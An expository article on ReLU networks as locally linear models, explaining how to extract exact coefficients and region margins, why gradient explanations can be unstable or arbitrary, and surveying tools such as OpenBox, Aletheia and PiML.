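# Piecewise linear neural networks as locally linear models, and the instability of their gradients as explanations

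## Background: networks made of linear pieces, and explanation by a local linear model

A piecewise linear neural network divides its input space into regions and computes a linear function, plus a constant, on each of them. Networks built with the rectified linear unit (ReLU), a very common activation function, belong to this class. Near almost any input, such a network is a weighted sum of the input features plus a constant. The weights are the derivatives of the output with respect to the features, which a computer can calculate exactly and with little computation. People use these weights to explain predictions, such as why a model turned down a loan application or which pixels led it to label a photograph "dog". But the regions are often tiny, so a slightly different input can have quite different weights.

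### The parts of a ReLU network

A feed-forward network passes its input through a series of layers, without loops. Write the input as a vector $x$ of $D$ numbers, the features. Each layer multiplies what it receives by a matrix of weights and adds a vector of constants, the biases. Every entry of the result belongs to one unit (or neuron), and the unit applies ReLU to it: $\max(0, z)$ passes a positive value unchanged and sets a negative one to zero. A last layer without ReLU produces the output. With $M$ hidden layers,

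$$a^0 = x, \qquad z^i = W^i a^{i-1} + b^i, \qquad a^i = \max(0, z^i), \qquad f(x) = W^{M+1} a^M + b^{M+1}.$$

A classifier computes one score $f_c(x)$, called a logit, for each class $c$. A final softmax function converts the logits into probabilities, $P_c = e^{f_c(x)} / \sum_k e^{f_k(x)}$. The logits are piecewise linear in $x$, but the probabilities are not, because softmax exponentiates the logits.

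Strictly speaking, a function of the form $w \cdot x$ is linear, while $w \cdot x + b$ is affine. Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*, describe ReLU networks as affine on each piece but call the pieces "linear regions", the usual term in the field. The constant $b$ is needed to reproduce the network's output, but not to work out how the output responds to a change in the input.

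The input gradient, $\nabla_x f(x)$, is the vector of derivatives of one output with respect to the $D$ features. The gradient used in training instead contains derivatives of the error with respect to the weights, and is used to update them. For an explanation, the trained weights stay fixed and only the input varies.

### A network with two units

Take a network with one input, two ReLU units and one output:

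$$f(x) = 1 + 2\max(0, x-1) - 3\max(0, x-3).$$

The first unit switches on when $x$ passes 1 and the second when $x$ passes 3.

| Input | First unit | Second unit | Output | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x < 1$ | off | off | $1$ | $0$ |
| $1 < x < 3$ | on | off | $2x - 1$ | $2$ |
| $x > 3$ | on | on | $8 - x$ | $-1$ |

The graph consists of three straight segments that meet at $x = 1$ and $x = 3$, so it has no gaps. At those two points the slope jumps, so the derivative does not exist.

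An input's activation pattern is the list of which units are on and which are off. A linear region is the set of inputs that share a pattern. This example has three patterns and three regions. The fourth combination, with the first unit off and the second on, never occurs because any $x$ above 3 is also above 1.

With more features, the segments become flat-sided regions of a higher-dimensional space. Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks*, explain that each unit in the first layer cuts the input space in two along a hyperplane, and each later layer cuts up the regions left by the earlier ones. Depth can create a very large number of regions. Hanin and Rolnick reproduce a construction in which $3n + 4$ units suffice for a one-input sawtooth with $2^n$ teeth, but adding a little random noise to the weights destroys most of the sawtooth. In ordinary networks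 for recognising handwritten digits, they counted the regions along lines through the origin and a training image and found roughly as many as the network had units.

*On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks* (2024) notes that other piecewise linear activation functions, such as leaky ReLU and maxout, divide the input domain in the same way. Convolutional, recurrent and residual networks are also piecewise linear if their other components are. Transformers, the networks behind current language models, generally are not.

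One subtlety about regions affects explanations. Stargalla and colleagues found six definitions of "linear region" in the literature, and the definitions disagree. Their small example has two inputs and two hidden layers of three units each, and computes

$$f(x_1, x_2) = \max(-x_2, \min(0, -x_1)).$$

It has seven activation patterns but only three linear functions: $0$, $-x_1$ and $-x_2$. So the coefficients may stay the same when an input moves into a region with a different activation pattern, although they cannot change within a region.

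### What a local linear explanation promises

Suppose an input $x_0$ lies inside a region on which $f(x) = w \cdot x + b$. Then for any change $\delta$ that stays in the region,

$$f(x_0 + \delta) - f(x_0) = w_1\delta_1 + w_2\delta_2 + \dots + w_D\delta_D.$$

This is a local linear model, and we can interpret it like a linear regression, with one coefficient per feature. If $w_3 = 0.8$, raising the third feature by 0.1 and leaving the others alone raises the output by 0.08. The features do not interact, so the effects of several changes add up. The size of a coefficient depends on the unit of its feature. For example, the coefficient for income is a thousand times larger when income is measured in thousands of pounds than when it is measured in pounds.

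These coefficients differ from those of an ordinary regression in two ways. They hold around one input, whereas a regression summarises a whole dataset. They also describe the model, which may be wrong about the world. If a network has learned that patients with a certain hospital code do well, the code will get a large coefficient, which correctly describes the network.

A list of correct coefficients can also be too long to be useful to a human reader. An image classifier, for example, may have hundreds of thousands of input features.

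### Derivatives and fitted models

Researchers have obtained local linear explanations in two ways. One is to differentiate the model. In *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*, Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2009) proposed the gradient of the predicted class probability as an "explanation vector" for a single data point. An entry is positive if the prediction rises as that feature increases and negative if it falls, and its absolute value measures how strongly the prediction changes.

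Their example with iris flowers shows why it is useful to have an explanation for each point. They trained a nearest-neighbour classifier to tell *Iris versicolor* from two other species, using the length and width of petals and sepals. The explanation vectors showed that *Iris setosa* flowers were not *versicolor* because their petals were too small, and that *Iris virginica* flowers were not because their petals were too large. A single importance score for the whole dataset would have shown that petal size matters, but not that it works in opposite directions for the two species.

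A nearest-neighbour classifier has no useful derivative, since its output changes in jumps. Baehrens and colleagues therefore fitted a smooth classifier to approximate its decisions, and differentiated that classifier instead. The smooth classifier is a surrogate, a simpler or more convenient model that one explains in place of the original. A ReLU network doesn't need a surrogate to provide a gradient, because its own gradient can be computed directly.

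In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) applied gradient-based explanation to large image classifiers. They started from a linear score, $w \cdot I + b$ for an image $I$, where the size of each weight gives the importance of its pixel. A deep network's score is far from linear, so they approximated it near a given image by its first-order Taylor expansion, a linear function whose weights are the score's derivatives at that image. One backward pass through the network computes these derivatives for every pixel. For a piecewise linear network, the approximation is exact within the linear region containing the image.

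They took the derivative of the logit. They had already preferred logits for the related task of generating images that a network scores highly for some class, because lowering the scores of the other classes is enough to raise a class's probability.

To test whether the resulting maps located objects, Simonyan and colleagues entered them in a localisation contest, using a colour-based segmentation step to fill in the outlines. The error was 46.4%, against 29.9% for the winner, but their network had not been trained on object positions. So large gradient entries tend to fall on the object. This gives only limited support to the regression reading, because the maps keep the absolute value of each derivative (the largest across the colour channels) and discard its sign.

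The other route is to fit a linear model to samples. The best-known method is LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) designed in *Why Should I Trust You?* to work on any classifier. LIME first translates the input into recognisable components, such as the words of a text or patches of an image. It then removes random subsets of these components, runs the classifier on each altered input, and gives each result a weight $\exp(-D^2/\sigma^2)$ that shrinks with the distance $D$ from the original. Finally, it fits a linear model with few non-zero coefficients to the weighted results. This takes many runs of the classifier, while computing the gradient takes one backward pass.

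Ribeiro and colleagues used it on a text classifier that distinguished posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy. They found a problem that they could not have seen from the accuracy alone. For one post, the influential words included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from message headers and have nothing to do with religion.

With LIME, the user chooses what counts as "local" through the width $\sigma$ and the choice of components, whereas the gradient's linear model applies within the network's own region around the input, which the user cannot choose. Neither method guarantees a good explanation. Ribeiro and colleagues concede that if the classifier is highly non-linear even close to the input, there may be no faithful linear explanation.

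### Infinitesimal changes and visible ones

A derivative describes infinitesimal changes, but people who read explanations usually have larger ones in mind, such as another thousand pounds of income or a patch of an image painted over.

The two-unit network above shows the gap. At $x = 2.99$ the slope is 2, so a reader would expect increasing $x$ by 1 to raise the output from 4.98 to 6.98, but the output falls to 4.01 at $x = 3.99$. At $x = 0.5$ the slope is zero, so the feature seems irrelevant, yet raising $x$ by 2 takes the output from 1 to 4. Baehrens and colleagues noticed a version of the zero-slope problem in their own method. The explanation vector can vanish at the centre of a cluster, where the classifier is most certain.

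This is why we need to state the size of the input change when we judge an explanation's faithfulness, meaning how well it describes what the network itself computes. At $x = 2.99$, the coefficient 2 is perfectly faithful for increases of up to 0.01 but misleading for an increase of 1.

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, state this worry as a theorem. They consider a user who knows only that the model belongs to some class of functions. Seeing the prediction at $x_0$ rules out every function that predicts something else there, and seeing the explanation may rule out more. They call the explanation informative if, with positive probability, it reduces the number of ways the remaining functions can label a random sample of other points. The gradient is not informative when the class is all differentiable functions, but it is when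 the class contains only functions with small gradients and low curvature.

Intuitively, a very small change to a function near $x_0$ can give it any gradient at $x_0$ and leave it unchanged everywhere else. A ReLU network with enough units can do nearly the same with a very small linear region around $x_0$.

The theorem covers the worst case over a class of functions, and a particular trained network may well be close to linear over the range the user cares about. But the user cannot tell from the gradient alone whether it is. Günther and colleagues suggest supplying further information with the explanation, such as how stable the function or the explanation is. For a piecewise linear network, one can compute such information by finding how far the linear region around the input extends.

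Methods that compare predictions at visibly altered inputs have a different weakness, which is that their coefficients don't exactly describe the network at the original input. *On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods* (2025) treats explainers that randomly mask parts of the input as finite differences, which measure the change in output over a step of some size. A derivative divides this change by the step size, so it captures even the smallest fluctuations in the function without dampening them. The masking methods don't divide by the step size, so small steps contribute little to the result. This smooths the function, which often suits the user's question better.

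### Unstable gradients and adversarial examples

An explanation is stable if it changes little when the input changes slightly. *Towards Robust, Locally Linear Deep Networks* (Lee, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, 2019) distinguishes unstable gradients from adversarial examples, which are small changes to the input that change the network's prediction. An unstable gradient affects the explanation instead, and either problem can occur without the other.

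In the example from Stargalla and colleagues, the gradient is unstable while the prediction is steady. When both features are positive, the network outputs minus the smaller of the two. At $(1.00, 1.01)$ the output is $-1$ and the coefficients are $(-1, 0)$, so the explanation attributes the output entirely to the first feature. At $(1.01, 1.00)$ the output is still $-1$, but the coefficients are $(0, -1)$, so the explanation attributes it entirely to the second. Someone comparing the two explanations would think the outputs had different reasons, even though the inputs are practically the same. *Exact and Consistent Interpretation for Piecewise Linear Neural Networks* (2018) makes this criticism of local explanation methods generally, saying that they may give inconsistent interpretations for inputs that a person cannot tell apart.

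A linear score that sums a thousand features illustrates the reverse case. Its gradient is perfectly stable because every coefficient is 1 at every input. But raising each feature by 0.01 raises the score by 10, which may be enough to change the predicted class. Lee and colleagues note that a stable gradient can be large or small. A large gradient makes adversarial examples easier to find, whether or not it is stable.

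The two problems are connected. Hanin and Rolnick argue that the typical distance from an input to the edge of its region gives a rough lower bound on the distance to an adversarial example, since two inputs in the same region are unlikely to get different labels. They offer this as a heuristic, and it fails for the thousand-feature score, where the whole space is a single region but a small change can still flip the label. A large linear region therefore does not guarantee resistance to adversarial examples, nor does such resistance guarantee stable explanations.

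Someone who wants to explain a prediction with a local linear model thus has to extract the coefficients from the network and then find the region in which they hold. In high dimensions, the computation needed for these two steps determines which methods are practical. They must then test the explanation at the scale of change that its readers care about. If it fails, they can give it up or try to repair it by averaging gradients over a neighbourhood or training the network differently.

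## Reading the exact linear model off a ReLU network

ReLU is non-linear only because it switches units on and off. One can find the linear model at a given input by running the network on that input and noting which units are on. With those states fixed, every remaining step multiplies by a matrix or adds constants, so the steps combine into one weighted sum of the features plus a constant.

### Multiplying the masked weights

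For each hidden layer $i$, write the on/off states as a diagonal matrix $D^i$, with a 1 for every unit that is on and a 0 for every unit that is off. This is the layer's mask. Throughout the linear region around the input, $\max(0, z^i) = D^i z^i$. Putting this into the equations of a network with two hidden layers gives $f(x) = w \cdot x + b$, with

$$w = W^3 D^2 W^2 D^1 W^1, \qquad b = b^3 + W^3 D^2 b^2 + W^3 D^2 W^2 D^1 b^1.$$

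Here $b$ without a superscript is the intercept, and the others are the layers' biases.

Each coefficient is a sum over all routes from one feature to the output. A route contributes the product of the weights along it, and the masks remove every route that passes through a unit that is off. If a whole layer is off, no routes remain, so the coefficients are all zero and the output is constant across the region. Sudjianto, Knauth and colleagues call such activation patterns trivial in *Unwrapping The Black Box of Deep ReLU Networks* (2020).

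For deeper networks the same calculation goes layer by layer. Let $A^i$ and $c^i$ be the coefficients and constants that express $z^i$ in terms of the input. Then $A^1 = W^1$, $c^1 = b^1$, and

$$A^{i+1} = W^{i+1} D^i A^i, \qquad c^{i+1} = W^{i+1} D^i c^i + b^{i+1}.$$

In *AffineLens*, Wei, Qi and colleagues (2026) prove by induction that this works at any depth. The recursion produces a linear formula for every hidden unit as well as for the output. The hidden-unit formulas describe the edges of the region, but explaining the output does not require them.

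Someone who only wants the output's coefficients can leave the work to the automatic differentiation in any deep-learning library. The derivative of ReLU is 1 where a unit is on and 0 where it is off, so the chain rule multiplies the same weights and masks. Backpropagation starts from the output end, and for a single output it carries one row of numbers from layer to layer instead of a whole matrix. One backward pass gives all $D$ coefficients. The intercept follows by subtraction:

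$$b = f(x) - \nabla_x f(x) \cdot x.$$

In PyTorch, a widely used library, the whole procedure takes five lines, where `c` is the number of the output to explain:

```python
model.eval()
x = torch.tensor([[1.0, 0.9]], requires_grad=True)
y = model(x)[0, c]
w, = torch.autograd.grad(y, x)
b = y - (w * x).sum()
```

### A worked example

Take a network with two features and two hidden layers of two units each. The first layer computes

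$$z_1 = x_1 + x_2 - 1, \qquad z_2 = x_1 - x_2,$$

and ReLU turns these into $a_1$ and $a_2$. The second layer and the output are

$$u_1 = a_1 - 2a_2 + 0.5, \qquad u_2 = a_1 + a_2 - 1.2, \qquad f = 2\max(0, u_1) + \max(0, u_2).$$

At the input $(1, 0.9)$, the forward pass gives $z = (0.9, 0.1)$, so both units of the first layer are on. Then $u = (1.2, -0.2)$, so only the first unit of the second layer is on, and the output is $2 \times 1.2 = 2.4$.

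The backward pass starts with the output weights, $(2, 1)$. The second layer's mask turns them into $(2, 0)$. Multiplying by the second layer's weights gives $(2, -4)$, the sensitivity of the output to $a_1$ and $a_2$. The first mask changes nothing, because both units are on. Multiplying by the first layer's weights gives $(2 - 4,\ 2 + 4) = (-2, 6)$. The intercept is $2.4 - (-2 \times 1 + 6 \times 0.9) = -1$, so near this input

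$$f(x) = -2x_1 + 6x_2 - 1.$$

Repeating the procedure at $(1, 1.1)$ gives a rather different model.

| | At $(1, 0.9)$ | At $(1, 1.1)$ |
|---|---|---|
| $z_1, z_2$ | $0.9,\ 0.1$ | $1.1,\ -0.1$ |
| First mask | on, on | on, off |
| $u_1, u_2$ | $1.2,\ -0.2$ | $1.6,\ -0.1$ |
| Second mask | on, off | on, off |
| Output | $2.4$ | $3.2$ |
| Linear model | $-2x_1 + 6x_2 - 1$ | $2x_1 + 2x_2 - 1$ |

The coefficient of $x_1$ changed sign because one unit switched off. Increasing $x_1$ lowers the output at the first input and raises it by the same amount at the second. Each linear model matches the network exactly within its own region.

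A quick way to test an extracted model is to move the input slightly and compare the model's prediction with the network's output. At $(1.02, 0.9)$ the first model predicts 2.36, and the network outputs 2.36. At $(1, 1.1)$ the first model predicts 3.6 but the network outputs 3.2, because the input has left the region. If the intercept came from the subtraction formula, the two will agree at the original input even if the coefficients are wrong, so comparing them there tests nothing.

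### The intercept

A common way to present a gradient explanation, called "gradient times input", is to multiply each coefficient by the feature's value, which gives each feature a contribution in units of the output. At $(1, 0.9)$ the contributions are $-2$ and $5.4$. They add up to 3.4, but the output is 2.4, because the contributions leave out the intercept of $-1$.

The intercept is what the local model would predict at the origin if it still held there. In this network the intercept is $-1$, but the output at $(0, 0)$ is 1 because the origin lies in a different region. The intercept also varies from region to region. At $(2, 1)$, where all four units are on, the linear model is $0x_1 + 6x_2 - 3.2$.

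The split between contributions and intercept depends on where each feature's scale has its zero. Suppose someone records $x_1$ as $x_1 + 10$ and adjusts the network's first bias vector to match. The network's output is unchanged and the coefficient is still $-2$, but the contribution of $x_1$ changes from $-2$ to $-22$ and the intercept from $-1$ to $19$. Switching a temperature from Celsius to kelvin causes the same problem. It is safer to compare the input with a reference input $x'$ in the same region, since the intercept cancels in $f(x) - f(x') = w \cdot (x - x')$.

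Many pipelines also standardise each feature before the network receives it, by subtracting a mean $m_j$ and dividing by a standard deviation $s_j$. The gradient entries $w_j$ are then the coefficients for the standardised features. The coefficients for the raw features are $w_j / s_j$, and the intercept is the original intercept minus $\sum_j w_j m_j / s_j$.

If every layer has zero bias, the intercept vanishes and the gradient alone reproduces the output, $f(x) = \nabla_x f(x) \cdot x$, to within about the computer's rounding error. Arcadia Science's *Equivalent linear mappings of deep networks are a promising path for biology* (2025) recommends building networks without biases. The researchers trained such networks to place cells on a two-dimensional map according to their gene activity, and used the coefficients to find which genes determined each cell's position. In simulated genetic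 data, averaging the gradients over the test set recovered each gene's true additive effect.

They report no loss of performance, but removing the biases limits what the network can learn. Without biases, doubling every feature leaves all the on/off states unchanged and doubles the output. A network with a single feature can therefore have only two slopes, one for positive values and one for negative, so it could not learn that an effect levels off at some threshold. Adding a constant feature equal to 1 lifts the restriction, but the intercept then returns as that feature's contribution.

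### Inputs on a boundary

If $z$ is zero for some unit, the unit is neither on nor off. Gaines and Bi (2026), in *Characterizing the Discrete Geometry of ReLU Networks*, give each unit a sign of $1$, $0$ or $-1$, and reserve $0$ for this case. In the worked example, $z_2 = 0$ at $(1, 1)$. Counting the unit as on gives the model $-2x_1 + 6x_2 - 1$, and counting it as off gives $2x_1 + 2x_2 - 1$. Both give the correct output of 3, and each holds on its own side of the line $x_1 = x_2$. The derivative does not exist at $(1, 1)$, so an accurate explanation includes both models.

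Software does not warn the user about this. PyTorch sets the derivative of ReLU at zero to 0, which treats the unit as off. Lee and colleagues allow treating the unit as either on or off, as long as the choice is consistent for all the derivatives in the network. But when several units are at zero together, even a consistent choice can produce coefficients that don't match the function anywhere nearby. For example, the function $\max(0, x) - \max(0, -x)$ equals $x$ everywhere, so its slope is always 1. At $x = 0$ both units are at zero, so PyTorch treats both as off and returns a slope of 0.

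An input drawn from a continuous distribution will almost never land on a boundary, but a blank input is more likely to. In a network without biases, an all-zero (black) image gives every unit a pre-activation of exactly zero. Before trusting the gradient, it is worth checking the forward pass for pre-activations of exactly zero and, if there are any, extracting the model at slightly shifted inputs.

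### Pooling, residual links and normalisation

Real networks contain more than weight matrices and ReLU, but many of the other parts are also linear once the activation pattern is fixed. A convolution is a matrix with many zeros and repeated entries. Average pooling, which replaces a patch of values by their mean, is linear too. Max-pooling keeps only the largest value in each patch, so its mask is a matrix that selects that value, and the activation pattern must record which value was largest. Leaky ReLU multiplies negative values by a small slope instead of setting them to zero, so that slope replaces the 0 in the mask. A residual link adds a block's input to its output. If the block's matrix without the link is $J$, its matrix with the link is $I + J$, where $I$ is the identity matrix.

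During training, batch normalisation rescales each unit's values by the mean and variance of the current batch, so the output for one example depends on the others. At inference it uses fixed averages stored during training, so it only multiplies by one constant and adds another. Wei and colleagues treat it in this mode. Dropout switches off random units during training and does nothing at inference. The first line of the code above therefore puts the model into inference mode. Without it, the gradient may describe a different function from the one used for predictions.

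### Which output to differentiate

A regression network has only one output to differentiate. For a classifier, the obvious choice is the logit of the predicted class, which Simonyan and colleagues used for their image maps. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, give a simple argument that the gradient of this logit can be arbitrary.

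Add the same function $g(x)$ to every logit. The probability of class $c$ becomes

$$\frac{e^{f_c(x) + g(x)}}{\sum_k e^{f_k(x) + g(x)}} = \frac{e^{g(x)}\, e^{f_c(x)}}{e^{g(x)} \sum_k e^{f_k(x)}} = P_c,$$

so no probability changes for any input. Neither does the training loss, which depends on the logits only through the probabilities. But the gradient of each logit changes by $\nabla g(x)$, which can be anything.

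Suppose the worked example is a classifier with two classes, A and B, where A's logit is $f$ and B's logit is always 0. At $(1, 0.9)$, the probability of A is about 0.92 and the gradient of A's logit is $(-2, 6)$. Adding $2x_1 - 6x_2$ to both logits leaves the probability unchanged, but the gradient of A's logit becomes $(0, 0)$, which would suggest that neither feature matters. The gradient of B's logit changes from $(0, 0)$ to $(2, -6)$.

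The difference between the two logits has the gradient $(-2, 6)$ before and after the change, because $g$ cancels. This difference is the log-odds of one class against the other, $f_c - f_k = \log(P_c / P_k)$. It is linear within the region, so one can read its coefficients like those of a logistic regression. Raising $x_1$ by 0.01 lowers the log-odds of A against B by 0.02.

With more than two classes, the explainer has to choose which class to compare the prediction with. The runner-up is a natural choice, though the explanation for "husky rather than wolf" may be quite different from the one for "husky rather than sofa". A binary classifier with a single output doesn't require this choice because its logit is already the log-odds.

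Differentiating the probability also removes the arbitrary part. The result is

$$\nabla P_c = P_c \sum_k P_k \left( \nabla f_c - \nabla f_k \right),$$

an average of the logit differences in which likely rivals count for more, scaled by $P_c$. But the probability is not linear within the region, and its gradient shrinks towards zero as the classifier becomes certain. In the example it is only about $(-0.15, 0.46)$. *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023) points out that the two kinds of gradient can disagree completely. If a feature raises all the logits equally, the probability gradient is zero for that feature while the logit gradient may be large.

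Someone could exploit this. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) describes an image classifier altered to add the same quantity to every logit, the sum of the activations at one corner position of the last pooling layer. The alteration changed the heatmaps based on logits but not the classifier's outputs or the heatmaps based on probabilities, so testing only the predictions could not have revealed it.

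Ordinary training does not deliberately add such a function, but the loss does not rule one out. Srinivas and Fleuret therefore asked why the logit gradients of ordinary image classifiers tend to highlight sensible parts of the picture. They suggest that each logit also roughly measures how typical an image is of its class. To test this, they trained 18-layer residual networks on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, with an extra loss term that strengthened this link. The gradient maps became clearer and more explanatory, although accuracy fell from 78.0% to 72.2%. Weakening the link made the maps worse. All these networks used a smooth relative of ReLU, so the result applies to piecewise linear networks only by analogy. If they are right, a clear gradient map of the "husky" logit may show which features the network has learned as typical of huskies, but explaining why it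 chose "husky" over "wolf" requires the difference between the two logits.

### OpenBox and exact extraction

In *Exact and Consistent Interpretation for Piecewise Linear Neural Networks*, Chu and colleagues turned masked multiplication into an explanation method called OpenBox. For each training example, OpenBox computes the activation pattern and, if the pattern is new, stores the linear classifier and the inequalities that define its region. It handles any piecewise linear activation function.

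The networks were small, and their training data produced far fewer patterns than the number possible. One network with two inputs and 22 hidden units could in principle have $2^{22}$ patterns, about 4.2 million, but its 20,000 training points produced only 266. Another, with ten hidden units, learned to tell ankle boots from bags in 28-by-28-pixel images. Its training images produced 78 of a possible 1,024 patterns.

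Chu and colleagues compared OpenBox with LIME on 600 test images for each of two tasks. The OpenBox models matched the network's predictions exactly. LIME's predictions were somewhat off for telling boots from bags and far off for the harder task of telling coats from pullovers, and some of its "probabilities" fell outside 0 to 1. OpenBox's exact match follows from the algebra, so it confirms that the code works but not that the explanations are useful. LIME also tries to approximate the network over a wider neighbourhood than a single linear region.

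The test of consistency is more informative. For each image, they compared the coefficients with those of its nearest neighbour in the data. The coefficients pointed in exactly the same direction for about half of the images, mainly because both images lay in the same region. For the other half, even a network with ten hidden units gave the nearest neighbour different coefficients. LIME was less consistent on every image. The consistency in the paper's title is therefore guaranteed only within each region.

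The exact coefficients were not always easy to interpret. On coats and pullovers, the network classified 86.8% of test images correctly, against 83.9% for logistic regression, but its coefficient maps were cluttered. Chu and colleagues then trained a version whose weights had to be non-negative and mostly zero. Its maps clearly highlighted the collar and chest of the coats and the shoulders of the pullovers, and its accuracy was 86.7%. For boots and bags, the constraint also cut the number of occupied regions from 78 to 3. OpenBox reads off a separate set of coefficients for each class's logit, so the logit-shift argument applies to it. With two classes, it is better to show the difference between the two sets.

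### Nearly one linear model per borrower

Sudjianto and colleagues, some of whom worked at the bank Wells Fargo, wanted to check whole models for uses such as credit risk. They extracted the linear model for every pattern that occurred in the training data and released the method as a Python package called Aletheia. Four examples show how the number of models grew.

| Data | Features | Training records (approx.) | Hidden layers | Linear models |
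|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated wave | 1 | 1,600 | 4 of 40 units | 64 |
| Two noisy circles | 2 | 1,600 | 4 of 40 units | 530 |
| Boston house prices | 13 | 400 | 2 of 20 units | 155 |
| FICO home-equity credit | 35 | 7,900 | 4 of 40 units | 7,423 |

The network trained on the credit data had almost as many linear models as there were borrowers. Most of these models apply to a region containing a single training record, so a large coefficient for the number of late payments is very weak evidence of a pattern among borrowers. Sudjianto and colleagues regard these regions as a sign of overfitting and propose merging them into neighbouring regions with more data. The merged model is simpler but no longer matches the original network exactly.

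To summarise thousands of linear models, they plotted all the coefficients of a feature side by side. If the coefficients are mostly large and share a sign, the feature pushes the prediction in one direction throughout the data. Mixed signs mean its effect depends on its own value or on the other features. They also defined a feature's "joint importance" as the sum of its squared coefficients, weighted by the number of training records in each region and divided by the total for all features and the intercept. With one record at each of the two inputs of the worked example, $x_1$ scores $(4 + 4)/50 = 0.16$ and $x_2$ scores $(36 + 4)/50 = 0.80$. The plot is more useful than this score because squaring hides the reversal in the effect of $x_1$.

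### Recent software

Most of Aletheia's functions are now part of PiML, a Python toolbox for interpretable models, according to PiML's *ReLU Neural Network* documentation page. Barua, Ahmed and Begum (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of ReLU Neural Networks Through Piecewise-Affine Mapping*, present Re3, a tool that applies the masked-matrix formulas to one input at a time. They say it needs less computation than OpenBox, which they describe as analysing every linear region. But OpenBox visits only the regions that contain data, so the difference in computation is smaller than they suggest. They also promise exact "what-if" analysis for any change to a feature, but the analysis is exact only while the changed input stays in its region, as the wrong prediction of 3.6 in the worked example shows.

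Other tools map the regions themselves. Wei and colleagues' AffineLens software lists every region inside a chosen box of inputs. A single layer of 64 units had 742 regions with two features and 2,149,855 with five, so a complete list is infeasible for most networks. Mylius-Kroken's *parx* (2026) returns the coefficients and intercept for any region it finds, but it is at an early stage and accepts only plain stacks of linear layers and ReLU. Gaines and Bi's *Relucent*, a PyPI package, takes an existing PyTorch network and an input and returns the inequalities that bound the input's region. The optimisation software it relies on limits the size of the network unless the user has a licence.

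## Finding the region in which the linear model holds

The coefficients $(-2, 6)$ of the worked example at $(1, 0.9)$ hold only until a hidden unit switches. We can calculate how far the input can move before that happens from the hidden units' linear formulas.

### One half-space for each unit

Lee and colleagues prove that a linear region is a convex polyhedron, a shape with flat sides and no dents, which may extend to infinity. They start from an input $x$, note which units are on, and go through the network layer by layer. Each first-layer unit computes the same linear function of the input everywhere, so keeping the unit in its state at $x$ confines the input to a half-space, the set of points on one side of a hyperplane.

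If another input $\bar x$ meets this condition for every first-layer unit, the first layer has the same mask at $\bar x$ as at $x$, so each second-layer unit computes the same linear function of the input at both points. Requiring a second-layer unit to keep the state it has at $x$ therefore restricts $\bar x$ to another half-space. The same reasoning applies to each later layer, and the region is the intersection of all the half-spaces.

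For a hidden unit $j$, let $z_j$ be its value before ReLU at $x$ and $g_j$ the gradient of that value with respect to the input. Let $s_j$ be $1$ if the unit is on and $-1$ if it is off. The region consists of all inputs $\bar x$ for which

$$s_j \left( z_j + g_j \cdot (\bar x - x) \right) \ge 0 \quad \text{for every hidden unit } j.$$

At $(1, 0.9)$, the units $z_1$, $z_2$ and $u_1$ are on and $u_2$ is off. With both first-layer units on, the second layer computes $u_1 = -x_1 + 3x_2 - 0.5$ and $u_2 = 2x_1 - 2.2$. The four conditions are

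$$x_1 + x_2 \ge 1, \qquad x_1 \ge x_2, \qquad -x_1 + 3x_2 \ge 0.5, \qquad x_1 \le 1.1.$$

Together they enclose a quadrilateral with corners at $(0.5, 0.5)$, $(0.625, 0.375)$, $(1.1, 0.533)$ and $(1.1, 1.1)$. The model $-2x_1 + 6x_2 - 1$ is exact everywhere inside it.

The region of inputs that share an activation pattern is convex, so if two inputs have the same pattern, every point on the straight line between them has it too. For example, if a loan applicant and a hypothetical copy of the applicant with £5,000 more income have the same pattern, the same linear model holds for every income in between. Hanin and Rolnick (2019) prove in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* that these regions are convex for any piecewise linear activation function, including leaky ReLU.

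The inequalities for later layers hold only around the input that produced them, so each region needs its own set. Hanin and Rolnick describe the boundary of a later unit as a "bent hyperplane", which can change direction where it meets the boundary of an earlier unit. In the example, the boundary of $u_1$ follows the line $-x_1 + 3x_2 = 0.5$ as far as $(0.625, 0.375)$, where $z_1$ switches off and the boundary turns to follow $x_1 - x_2 = 0.25$.

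Max-pooling adds conditions, because the largest value in each patch has to stay the largest. Lee and colleagues show that a pooling unit with $N$ inputs adds $N - 1$ half-spaces, one for each of the other inputs. They recommend average pooling or convolutions with larger strides, which add no such conditions.

### The distance to the nearest edge

A list of inequalities is hard to read when a network has thousands of units. The margin summarizes the list in one number, the distance from the input to the nearest edge of its region. This distance depends on the norm used. The Euclidean ($\ell_2$) norm measures straight-line distance, the $\ell_1$ norm adds up the absolute changes in all the features, and the $\ell_\infty$ norm takes the largest absolute change in any one feature.

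A change $\delta$ in the input shifts the value of unit $j$ by $g_j \cdot \delta$. If the change has size at most $\epsilon$ in the $\ell_p$ norm, the largest possible shift is $\epsilon \lVert g_j \rVert_q$, where $\lVert \cdot \rVert_q$ is the dual norm. The dual of $\ell_1$ is $\ell_\infty$ and vice versa, while $\ell_2$ is its own dual. The unit cannot switch until the shift reaches $|z_j|$, so

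$$\text{margin}_p(x) = \min_j \frac{|z_j|}{\lVert g_j \rVert_q}.$$

Lee and colleagues derive the Euclidean case and credit the general formula to Croce, Andriushchenko and Hein, who found it at about the same time. A unit with a zero gradient, such as one after a layer that is entirely off, cannot switch anywhere in the region, so the minimum should exclude it.

The formula gives these distances at $(1, 0.9)$:

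| Unit | Value | Gradient | Euclidean distance | $\ell_1$ distance | $\ell_\infty$ distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $z_1$ | $0.9$ | $(1, 1)$ | $0.636$ | $0.9$ | $0.45$ |
| $z_2$ | $0.1$ | $(1, -1)$ | $0.071$ | $0.1$ | $0.05$ |
| $u_1$ | $1.2$ | $(-1, 3)$ | $0.379$ | $0.4$ | $0.3$ |
| $u_2$ | $-0.2$ | $(2, 0)$ | $0.1$ | $0.1$ | $0.1$ |

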